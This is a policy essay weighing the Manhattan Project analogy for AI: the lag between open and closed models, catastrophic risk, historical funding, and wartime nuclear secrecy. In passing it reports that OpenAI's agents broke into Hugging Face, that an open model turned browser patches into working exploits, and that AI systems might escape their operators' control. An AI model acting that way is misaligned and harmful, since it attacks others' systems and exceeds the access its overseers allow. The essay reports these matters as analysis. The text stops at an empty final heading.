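The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, with some help from spies at Los Alamos. For AI, the nearest publicly measurable equivalent is the delay before an open-weight model, which anyone can download, matches the best closed models. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), found that this delay has averaged four months since January 2026. That is about a twelfth of the Soviet delay.

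The average gap in Edwards and Emberson's data was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. As an example of the lag, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released with open weights in April 2026, scored just under 152, close to the 153 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. Both scores have margins of error several points wide, so an average over many models is more reliable than any one pair.

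Other researchers have measured different models and skills. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a similar measurement. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days an open model took to reach an earlier frontier score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* considers how far American restrictions might set Chinese developers back.

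| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record, 1945–49 | First Soviet nuclear test with first American test | 49 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open models with best closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, with closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, its successor, with closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
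| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models with Western ones, general ability | Up to 9 months, as a projection |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Two open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, with closed models | 93 and 177 days |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests, which developers can prepare for, with those on private tests and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber work than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open model at its release. But doubling the four-month estimate would still give a gap of only eight months, about a sixth of the Soviet delay.

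The comparison with 1949 is imperfect in other ways. A nuclear test either works or fails, while models differ by degrees. Four months of AI progress may also matter more than four months of bomb design did. Open models show how fast the technology reaches everyone. In 1949 only one more government got the bomb, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run GLM-5.3. Followers can also train their own models without stealing weights, by using published methods or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Many people in the industry think Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, although several leading Chinese companies deny it.

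Governments and companies can lengthen the delay somewhat. Tom's Hardware bases its nine-month projection on tighter American rules for renting out chips and better defences against distillation. A country that leads in AI can therefore expect to stay ahead by months, perhaps most of a year, but it is unlikely to have the four-year monopoly that the United States had with the bomb.

### The danger of misuse or failure

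In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Elon Musk called AI a significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, but this is one expert's judgement and nobody has a method for checking it.

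The demonstrated dangers are smaller but real. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so attackers can try to work out the weakness it repairs. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anyone who downloads the model could do the same. However, defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026.

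Hiroshima showed the world what a nuclear weapon could do. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and Hatz finds that scholars often cite the resulting lack of agreement about its danger as a reason why nuclear-style treaties would be harder to reach. AI Frontiers leaves open whether AI's help to would-be makers of biological or nuclear weapons is real or hypothetical, and notes that training more physicists can also spread dangerous knowledge. Still, the premise is only that a catastrophe is possible, which is hard to deny for systems that can already break into other companies' computers.

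### State ownership and direction

An opinion article in Mint calls the Manhattan Project and AI development "polar opposites" because the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. Private firms built modern AI and sell it to the public. Tooze traces the technology to the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, at a time when much research spending had moved from governments to companies. As the cost of AI grew, those companies turned to Wall Street for funding, so investors now have a large stake in how fast the companies move.

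The contrast in funding is easy to exaggerate. An essay for the Observer Research Foundation puts the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in today's money and Google's AI research budget over the previous decade at about $200 billion. But the Google figure is roughly what its parent company spent on all research and development from 2013 to 2022. Private interests also shaped the nuclear arms race. Tooze cites a Brookings study that put American nuclear spending at $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of this went to contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed. However, their customer was a government, and they couldn't sell warheads on the open market.

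Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares who has the final say over nuclear weapons and AI. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, while the head of a company can decide to release a powerful AI model. Gibbons finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. But a launch kills directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two specialists who see "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world.

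A state can direct the companies within its borders and, in principle, take them over. But it can't own AI the way the US government owned nuclear materials after 1946, because capable models are already on computers around the world.

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz is more favourable to the analogy because she asks what researchers can learn from it rather than how closely the two technologies match. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "Atoms for Peace", then followed up the reference lists. She included works that focused on AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear experience. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements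 or law to particular uses of AI.

The 43 works that remained fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These studies examine the years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at international control, when scientists and governments had to act before they knew what the technology would become.
- **International security.** Researchers here borrow ideas about deterrence and about controlling key materials, and ask how rivals might avoid a dangerous competition.
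- **International institutions.** Many of these works consider the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for AI. Most conclude that a direct copy would fail because software changes quickly and is hard to monitor.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** The most optimistic group looks at how countries regulate nuclear power stations, along with aircraft and medicines, and recommends similar audits, liability rules and accident reporting.

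Across these areas, Hatz finds three uses for the analogy that don't require AI to resemble the bomb closely. It gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing where the two cases differ. It also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and one study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI could draw the same response. Finally, the analogy makes bolder options for AI, such as giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous work, harder to dismiss as absurd, because governments once seriously discussed a similar idea for nuclear technology.

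This is a fair account of what careful researchers do, but the review's selection rules favour this picture. A scholar who thinks nuclear history has little to teach AI policy is unlikely to write a nuclear case study with recommendations for AI. The review therefore can't show how often the analogy misleads people, especially outside universities. Hatz also acknowledges that AI may change so fast that a different period of nuclear history becomes the most relevant before researchers finish studying the current one.

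Gibbons and Tooze are more concerned with politicians. Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy, and Tooze says that the White House's reference to the Manhattan Project lends AI urgency, tragedy and reassurance at once. A minister who promises a new Manhattan Project will probably not mention the differences between chips and uranium that a researcher can discuss at length, and the audience will remember that the first project succeeded.

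### The reply from catastrophic risk

Defenders of the comparison can accept nearly all these technical differences, because the two arguments below do not depend on chips resembling uranium. Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, argues that AI belongs beside nuclear weapons rather than electrification because it brings similar systemic risks and need for coordination. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why people at AI companies keep working on something they think might destroy civilisation. Manhattan Project scientists may be the only precedent, and Tallarita finds that their reasons sound much like those AI developers give today.

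This reply justifies taking AI as seriously as nuclear weapons, but it doesn't justify the same policies. The 2023 statement on extinction listed pandemics alongside nuclear war, yet nobody concludes from the danger of pandemics that a country should race to develop the most dangerous virus. Whether secrecy or state ownership would reduce a danger depends on how the technology works and spreads, so the technical differences between AI and nuclear weapons still matter when choosing policies. The reply can also be used to argue against racing, because if a failure of control could kill everyone, winning the race wouldn't protect the winner.

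*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, objects that comparing AI to nuclear war revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War. It suggests nuclear winter is a better comparison, because disinformation and other effects of AI could disrupt global systems in uncertain, complicated ways. Nuclear winter fits the harms already under way better than a single explosion does, but it is less suited to the sudden loss of control that Wang and Hinton fear.

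### Electricity, aviation and the space race

Ding and Dafoe's infrastructure logic implies that if AI is like electricity, a government should concentrate on spreading its use. That is good economic advice, but electricity is a poor guide to the worst dangers of AI, because nobody feared that a power station would escape its operators' control, as an AI system might.

AI could be governed like aviation, through common standards, certification and public investigation of accidents. AI Frontiers recommends the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model, along with bodies that oversee medicines and telecommunications. Aircraft are military assets too, yet the Soviet Union joined the aviation body in 1970, during the Cold War. The model's weakness is that air safety improved through repeated accidents, each of them limited. Regulators could learn from small AI failures in the same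 way, but perhaps not from a catastrophic one.

Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and under civilian control. At their peaks, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took around 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, equivalent to some $100 billion today. Their version for AI would pay for education, safety research, energy and local offices to help small businesses use the technology. They argue that a secret military programme would destroy public trust in AI, as the association with weapons helped destroy trust in nuclear power. They also think it would provoke a militarised race, which China might win because it is so good at building large infrastructure.

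Apollo was itself a race to a single destination, however, and NASA's last Moon landing came in 1972, little more than three years after the first. That makes it an odd precedent for spreading a technology through an economy over decades, though it may be a better guide to motives. One of the works Hatz reviewed emphasises the role of prestige in the space race and suggests that prestige may also drive the American and Chinese rivalry in AI.

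### Policies that depend on the weaker premises

Two of the five premises hold up reasonably well. A catastrophe is possible, and for now few organisations can build the most capable models. The claim that the first to succeed gains a decisive advantage remains unproven. Keeping rivals from copying the technology works only for months, and governments cannot own the technology as a whole, although they can direct their own companies.

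The case for a crash programme to build superintelligence first depends heavily on the unproven claim that AI systems will soon improve themselves fast enough to keep the leader ahead of every rival. If they don't, and rivals can catch up within a year, the programme gains only a short lead at great expense. Its supporters therefore need evidence of such rapid self-improvement, which general comparisons with 1945 don't provide.

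A permanent non-proliferation system for AI would need an ingredient that outsiders can't obtain, and chips fill uranium's role only partly and perhaps temporarily. Export controls are better justified as a way to gain time. AI Frontiers says the important question is then how the leading country uses that time. Plans to slow AI development while staying ahead of China face the same limit, because the delay can last only as long as the lead.

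Some current oversight is also based on the assumption that dangerous abilities will stay inside closed models. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but, according to The Next Web, did not cover open ones as of August 2026. If AISI and Epoch AI are right about the lag, open models outside the framework will match today's closed models in cyber ability within four to seven months.

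Safety tests, accident reporting and better protection for model weights don't require a decisive advantage or a lasting monopoly. Neither does using the lag between closed and downloadable models for defence. When a closed model shows a dangerous new skill, software companies, hospitals and banks have a few months to fix the weaknesses it can exploit before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

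## What does the framing do to funding?

The US government spent nearly $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. A programme with no proven design and no firm cost estimate would have had trouble getting past a congressional committee in peacetime. During the war, the Army kept the money inside broader War Department accounts. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives what the money was for, and the House approved it without debate.

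Fear of losing also led the Army to pay for several methods of producing bomb material at once, because nobody knew in 1942 which would work. These included three ways of enriching uranium at Oak Ridge and a group of plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. When copper for the enrichment magnets ran short, the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to replace it. Paying for four methods to be sure of one makes sense if finishing late could lose the war, but much less sense if it would only mean losing a few months' advantage.

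The years after Sputnik provide a rough test of how the framing itself affects funding, because two presidents faced the same rival and responded differently. Dwight Eisenhower warned that the Soviets were "waging total cold war" and created NASA, the civilian space agency, but he did not commit the country to an all-out race. John Kennedy made that commitment in May 1961. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's budget rose from $744 million that year to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent of all federal spending. The comparison isn't clean, since the Soviet Union had put the first man in orbit six weeks before Kennedy's speech. Still, the danger from Soviet rockets seems very unlikely to have grown as much as the budget, which rose about eightfold in five years.

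Nuclear weapons cost far more than either programme. The $5.5 trillion total that Tooze cites appears in Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* and comes from *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study led by Stephen Schwartz. It includes the cost of delivering, controlling and defending against the weapons as well as building them. *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the total at roughly 29 per cent of all US military spending from 1940 to 1996. The American Institute of Physics (1998) puts it at about 11 per cent of all federal spending, or nearly $98 billion a year.

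On the same accounting, Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (2008) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project up to August 1945 at $20 billion, less than half of one per cent of the total. At the later average rate, the United States spent that much about every eleven weeks.

### Why the spending continued

The United States began the Manhattan Project to get the bomb before Germany did, but Germany surrendered two months before the first test. Rivalry with the Soviet Union then became the reason to keep building weapons. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, the US arsenal grew from two weapons in 1945 to more than 32,000. Much of the spending on these weapons was a response to a real Soviet build-up, although some was a response to a "missile gap" that did not exist.

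Spending after the Cold War is better evidence of inertia. By 1998 the United States had stopped producing new weapons, but it still spent about $35 billion a year on its nuclear arsenal, according to The Washington Post's *U.S. Has Spent $5.8 Trillion on Nuclear Arms Since 1940, Study Says* (1998). Keeping the stockpile reliable cost $4.5 billion of that, about as much as in years when the factories were still making weapons. Not all of this was waste, because old warheads need maintenance and Russia still had thousands of its own.

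Laboratories are one reason such spending lasts. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that most of the national laboratories that grew out of wartime research still operate. After the war, Congress argued for five years over how to fund science in peacetime. By the time it created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over many of the remaining wartime contracts.

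Hiring contractors also makes a program harder to cancel. NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, preferred to hire private firms, partly because he disliked a large government payroll and partly because the money would strengthen the aerospace industry. The number of people working for NASA's contractors rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while its own staff reached only 34,300. Each large contract gave a member of Congress jobs to defend. Cancelling it would have saved taxpayers in other districts a few dollars each, which is rarely enough to decide a vote.

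Yet Apollo's contractors could not save the programme. NASA's share of federal spending fell to 1.9 per cent by 1970, and from 1975 it stayed between 0.75 and 1 per cent, close to its level before Kennedy's speech. By 1988 the agency and its contractors together employed about 52,000 people. Defence research is also vulnerable to cuts. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) find in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* that when recent governments cut deficits, most of the cuts to federal research and development (R&D) fell on defence.

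The difference between Apollo and the nuclear arsenal probably comes from their goals. The United States won the race to the Moon in July 1969, but deterrence has to continue for as long as the rival does. A race for AI "dominance" resembles deterrence in that officials have named no achievement that would end it.

Rivalry with China can also revive the race to the Moon. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that the Trump administration wanted to cut NASA's budget by 24 per cent for 2026, but lawmakers agreed on $24.4 billion, almost as much as the year before. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* justifies giving NASA $24.9 billion for 2027 partly by saying it would position the country to "win the race against China to the Moon".

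### Did the money make the economy more productive?

Supporters of crash programmes often promise prosperity as well as security. Economists have tested that promise against the historical record, and their findings depend heavily on what the money was spent on.

Gross and Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran much of America's wartime research on radar, penicillin and electronics, and paid for early work on fission before the Army took over. Between 1940 and 1945, OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Gross and Sampat collected every contract from the archives and matched them to patent records. They compared "clusters" (one technology in one county) by the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that OSRD had funded.

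Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in the clusters that later received heavy OSRD funding and in the rest. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with no OSRD money. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patenting in 1960 was ten times its pre-war level. Later federal money helped, but it doesn't explain the growth. New firms and inventors arrived, learned from one another and attracted others. Patents are only a rough measure of useful invention, but related high-tech industries in these counties also gained firms and jobs.

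However, OSRD is a favourable case. The federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture before the war, so the first large contracts could have an unusually large effect. Many of the resulting technologies also had obvious civilian uses.

The space race looks less impressive. NASA chose firms that were already good at relevant work and might have grown anyway. To account for this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet technology to identify what a space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the counties and industries that already had those skills. They compared manufacturing there with manufacturing elsewhere from 1947 to 1992.

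In the published version, Kantor and Whalley (2025) report only modest economic effects. In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), they write that the industries that received NASA money grew by 35 to 50 per cent but did not become much more productive, and that neither other local industries nor neighbouring counties benefited. An extra dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents. For government spending in general, the figure is usually 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches.

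The 2023 draft had put the gain at $1.60 per dollar. A revision this large makes the exact number hard to trust, but neither version found evidence that NASA's technology made nearby firms more productive. The study also leaves out universities, NASA's own centres, services and foreign countries, so it may miss some of the benefits. Whalley advises judging a Moon programme by how much one values reaching the Moon.

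A separate dispute is whether government money displaces private research or increases it. It could displace private research because companies stop paying for work that the state will fund, or because both compete for the same scientists. It could increase private research if public projects make new products possible. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tested this with data on industries across OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) and on individual French firms.

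Governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make public money look more effective than it is. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence research spending, which tend to follow wars and foreign threats more than any one industry's prospects. They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded R&D and some gain in productivity.

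Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, are less optimistic about defence. They examined every major change in research budgets at five American agencies since the Second World War and tracked the effects on the whole economy for up to 15 years. Private R&D rose after an increase in defence research, but the rise later reversed, and they found little evidence of a lasting gain in productivity. Non-defence research did far better, with estimated returns of 140 to 210 per cent. They suggest that classification keeps military results from spreading, and that defence money goes mainly to developing products while more civilian money goes to basic research. Military benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear.

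Their result appears to conflict with Kantor and Whalley's, because NASA accounts for most of the extra dollars in the non-defence category. But the two studies measure different things, and a comparison between counties would miss an effect that spreads across the whole country. For AI policy, both studies imply that racing to a specific goal is an unreliable way to buy general economic growth, and that governments that want growth should put more of the money into basic research whose results others can use.

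### The Genesis Mission and its budget

The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, Trump's shared AI platform for scientists, and wants it to double the productivity of American R&D. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for projects that included an "American Science Cloud" and a consortium to build scientific models. The following March, it opened a $293 million competition for teams from national laboratories, universities and companies to apply AI to more than 20 problems in fields such as manufacturing, biotechnology and nuclear energy.

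The Department of Energy chose nearly 300 projects in July, and its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that responses to the call came from all 50 states. Spreading the work so widely may be good science policy. It also gives many members of Congress a reason to support the programme, much as Glennan's contracts did for NASA.

About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by its first anniversary, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies had promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to their models. But Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for the mission. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office, mainly to build AI supercomputers,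 and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November 2026 would provide up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The department was operating at 2026 spending levels under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December.

No official in charge of the Genesis Mission has said how much money it needs in total. Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, said the amount was hard to define (FedScoop, *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*). The Manhattan Project had no reliable total either, but it still got the money. Congress makes Genesis compete for funding like an ordinary science programme. In securitisation terms, Congress is the audience that controls the budget, and it hasn't accepted that the nation's survival depends on Genesis.

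Funding for AI could come at the expense of other science. The budget request that included the $1.2 billion also proposed cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13 per cent, to $7.1 billion. It would have cut the NSF from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that he welcomed the Genesis money but worried about the cuts, since the NSF had funded decades of the research behind today's AI. Congress had largely ignored similar proposals for 2026. If lawmakers accept both the new spending and the cuts, the nuclear framing will have shifted research money without increasing the total.

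### Defence budgets and Chinese state funds

The Pentagon spends more, but its AI spending is hard to count because AI is part of many larger systems. Its fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about $9.4 billion of it for aerial drones. Much of this money would buy airframes, engines and boats, so the amount for AI itself is smaller. Even the total defence budget for 2027 was unsettled in November 2026. Trump had called for $1.5 trillion, while the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel expected something closer to $1 trillion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Any AI figure in that year's budget is therefore a request that Congress may change.

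China's government relies more on investment funds than on annual grants. A national fund for AI companies, set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The third round of China's main chip fund raised 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in 2024 from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. In March 2025, officials announced a venture fund for AI, quantum technology and other new industries, which they hoped would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years.

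Comparing these sums directly with Genesis overstates China's spending on AI, because the funds last for many years, are meant to earn a financial return, and cover chips and other technologies as well as AI. Local governments add more money, though some of it pays for duplicate projects. Private investment is important in China too. Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI, more than the national chip fund raised.

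### Manhattan, Apollo and AI as shares of GDP

American companies spend far more than any of these governments. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in combined capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Most of it is for data centres and their chips.

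Spending from different decades is easier to compare as a share of each year's gross domestic product (GDP), because both prices and the economy have grown. The Manhattan Project spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, nearly all in three years, or some $0.6 billion a year. American GDP averaged just under $220 billion in those years, so the project took about 0.3 per cent of it. In the project's most expensive year, the share was closer to the 0.4 per cent that Chessen and Martell give.

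| Spending | Amount in a year | US GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, average for 1943–45 | $0.6 billion | $219 billion | 0.3% |
| Apollo alone, 1966 | $3 billion | $815 billion | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, 1966 | $5.9 billion | $815 billion | 0.7% |
| Genesis Mission, if agencies spent all their commitments in 2026 | $5 billion | $32 trillion | 0.02% |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | $32 trillion | 0.04% |
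| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $725 billion | $32 trillion | 2.3% |

The GDP figure for 2026 is an estimate. The last row overstates AI's share because the companies build some of their data centres abroad, import much of the equipment and spend part of the money on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but it also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and every other company. Even if only half the money counted as American spending on AI, it would be 1.1 per cent of GDP, nearly three times Apollo's share in 1966.

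Investment in AI already exceeds the scale of the Manhattan Project, and the nuclear framing didn't create it. AI companies' spending began to climb after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, two years before a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. The companies were competing with one another for customers. Talk of a race with China may have made investors more confident that Washington would not obstruct the companies, but nobody has measured the size of that effect.

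R&D spending across the whole economy has also shifted from government to business. *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* (Pethokoukis, 2025) reports that in the 1960s the government spent about 2 per cent of GDP on R&D and business about 1 per cent, and that those shares have since swapped. Advocates who want to repeat Apollo's budget are therefore asking the government to do what companies are already doing. A better argument for public money, which doesn't depend on a race between countries, is that companies neglect some kinds of research.

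### Permits, power and the possibility of rescue

If money is plentiful, a government can help most by providing what money alone is slow to buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department then picked four sites, including Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. These three made material for nuclear weapons during the Cold War and still have the land, security and power connections from that work. Biden had also offered federal sites for AI data centres in his last week in office, which suggests that the policy would exist without the Manhattan Project comparison.

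Electricity is a tighter constraint, since a power station can take longer to build than the data centre it supplies. The Energy Department has used emergency powers to keep several old coal plants running past their retirement dates, and officials have cited AI's growing demand for electricity as one reason to keep such plants open. Little of this appears in the federal budget, because electricity customers pay for the plants. People nearby also breathe the smoke. Calling AI vital to national survival makes these burdens easier to justify, and they get less scrutiny than a grant would because they don't go through Congress as spending.

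Procurement gives the government a smaller role than it had in the Cold War. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $800 million, that would be about 0.1 per cent of what the four largest spenders planned to invest in 2026. Contracts are therefore a minor source of money, but they can still matter through their conditions and through the reputation a company gains from having the Pentagon as a customer.

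Loans and shareholdings expose taxpayers to more risk. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. The government had taken a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, a struggling chipmaker, that August, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. National security was part of the case for saving Intel, which owns some of the few advanced chip factories in the United States.

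In November 2025, a public argument broke out over whether AI developers could expect similar help. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a conference that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips, then said she had worded this badly. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed.

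Sacks's argument works if one company fails because it made worse decisions than its rivals, but not if they all borrowed on the same wrong forecast of demand. In that case, officials who had called AI leadership essential to survival would find it hard to let the data centres shut down while China kept building. Congress faced a similar choice in 1971, when it guaranteed $250 million of loans to Lockheed, a major defence contractor whose civilian airliner had nearly bankrupted it. The Senate approved the guarantee by one vote, and Lockheed eventually repaid the loans.

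Expecting a government rescue can do harm even if the rescue never comes. If lenders believe Washington will step in, they charge less interest on risky loans, so companies borrow and build more than they otherwise would. A government that wants to avoid this should say in advance which assets it would protect. For example, it could keep power stations and data centres running under new owners while shareholders and lenders took their losses.

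### Money for safety research

Public money for AI safety research is tiny compared with all of this, although nobody has a complete count. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the government's AI safety institute, which became the testing centre CAISI. Britain started its equivalent in 2023 with £100 million, and in 2025 announced a £15 million international fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The $293 million Genesis competition alone was worth more than these three sums together.

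A direct ratio of safety spending to capability spending would be misleading. Capital spending buys buildings and chips, while safety research mostly needs people and a modest amount of computing. Companies also do safety work without publishing its cost, and work that makes a model more reliable can count as both safety and capability work. Even so, $10 million is a small budget for a government that wants to test systems costing billions, and Congress could multiply it many times without affecting any AI race.

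The nuclear framing has done more to fund export controls than research into how AI might fail. The Senate's 2027 draft would give $414 million to the bureau that enforces the controls, more than twice its 2025 budget. Congress evidently finds keeping technology from China a more persuasive reason to spend, even though both efforts are cheap by the industry's standards.

Spending too little on safety at the start can also be expensive later. Brookings estimates that the United States will need another $340 billion, in 1996 dollars, to dismantle nuclear weapons, dispose of their materials and clean up the sites. That is 17 times what it spent on the Manhattan Project up to August 1945.

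## What does the framing do to secrecy?

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists, three years before the US Army took over the bomb project. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, suspected that a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others, which would make a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb possible. He feared Germany would build one first, so he asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing their measurements of those neutrons.

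Leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold fission research from publication, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. The physicist Henry Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account the US government released in August 1945, that Joliot-Curie refused apparently because the *Physical Review* had already printed one letter, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Joliot-Curie published, and papers on fission kept appearing for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit, an American physicist, proposed a committee to screen papers for all American journals, and editors cooperated.

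MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study by Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, of how much difference Szilard made. It concludes that he kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons. An agreement among dozens of scientists to withhold results failed because Joliot-Curie refused, and his paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

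The best-known claim for Szilard's success concerns graphite. The reactor he had in mind needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and American measurements showed that very pure graphite would work. The Americans kept this secret, while German physicists rejected graphite and spent the war trying to get enough heavy water instead. In the usual account, the Germans had made an error that an American paper would have corrected. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes this, finding that both sides used a wrong value in their calculations and that Walther Bothe, who made the German measurements, was right that German graphite was impractical. The Americans had an advantage because they could make their graphite from very pure petroleum coke. The Germans might still have learned from an American publication that purer graphite was worth the effort, so secrecy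 may have helped, but less than the usual account implies.

### Compartmentalisation under Groves

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replaced voluntary restraint with background checks, secrecy oaths, code names and compartmentalisation. At Oak Ridge, thousands of young women adjusted the dials of machines that enriched uranium without knowing what the machines made. Groves wanted to limit what any one spy could learn and thought people worked better if they kept to their own task.

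Many scientists thought the opposite. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, insisted on a regular meeting where his scientists could discuss the whole project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the young soldiers who did calculations there worked far faster once he had permission to tell them what the numbers were for. He also said that when he visited Oak Ridge, workers who knew little about the material they handled were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Oppenheimer told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers there were told why the rules mattered.

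Compartmentalisation did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, or David Greenglass, an American machinist, from passing information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Groves later admitted to Congress that his system was better at preventing leaks to the press, allies and legislators than at catching spies, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021).

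### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

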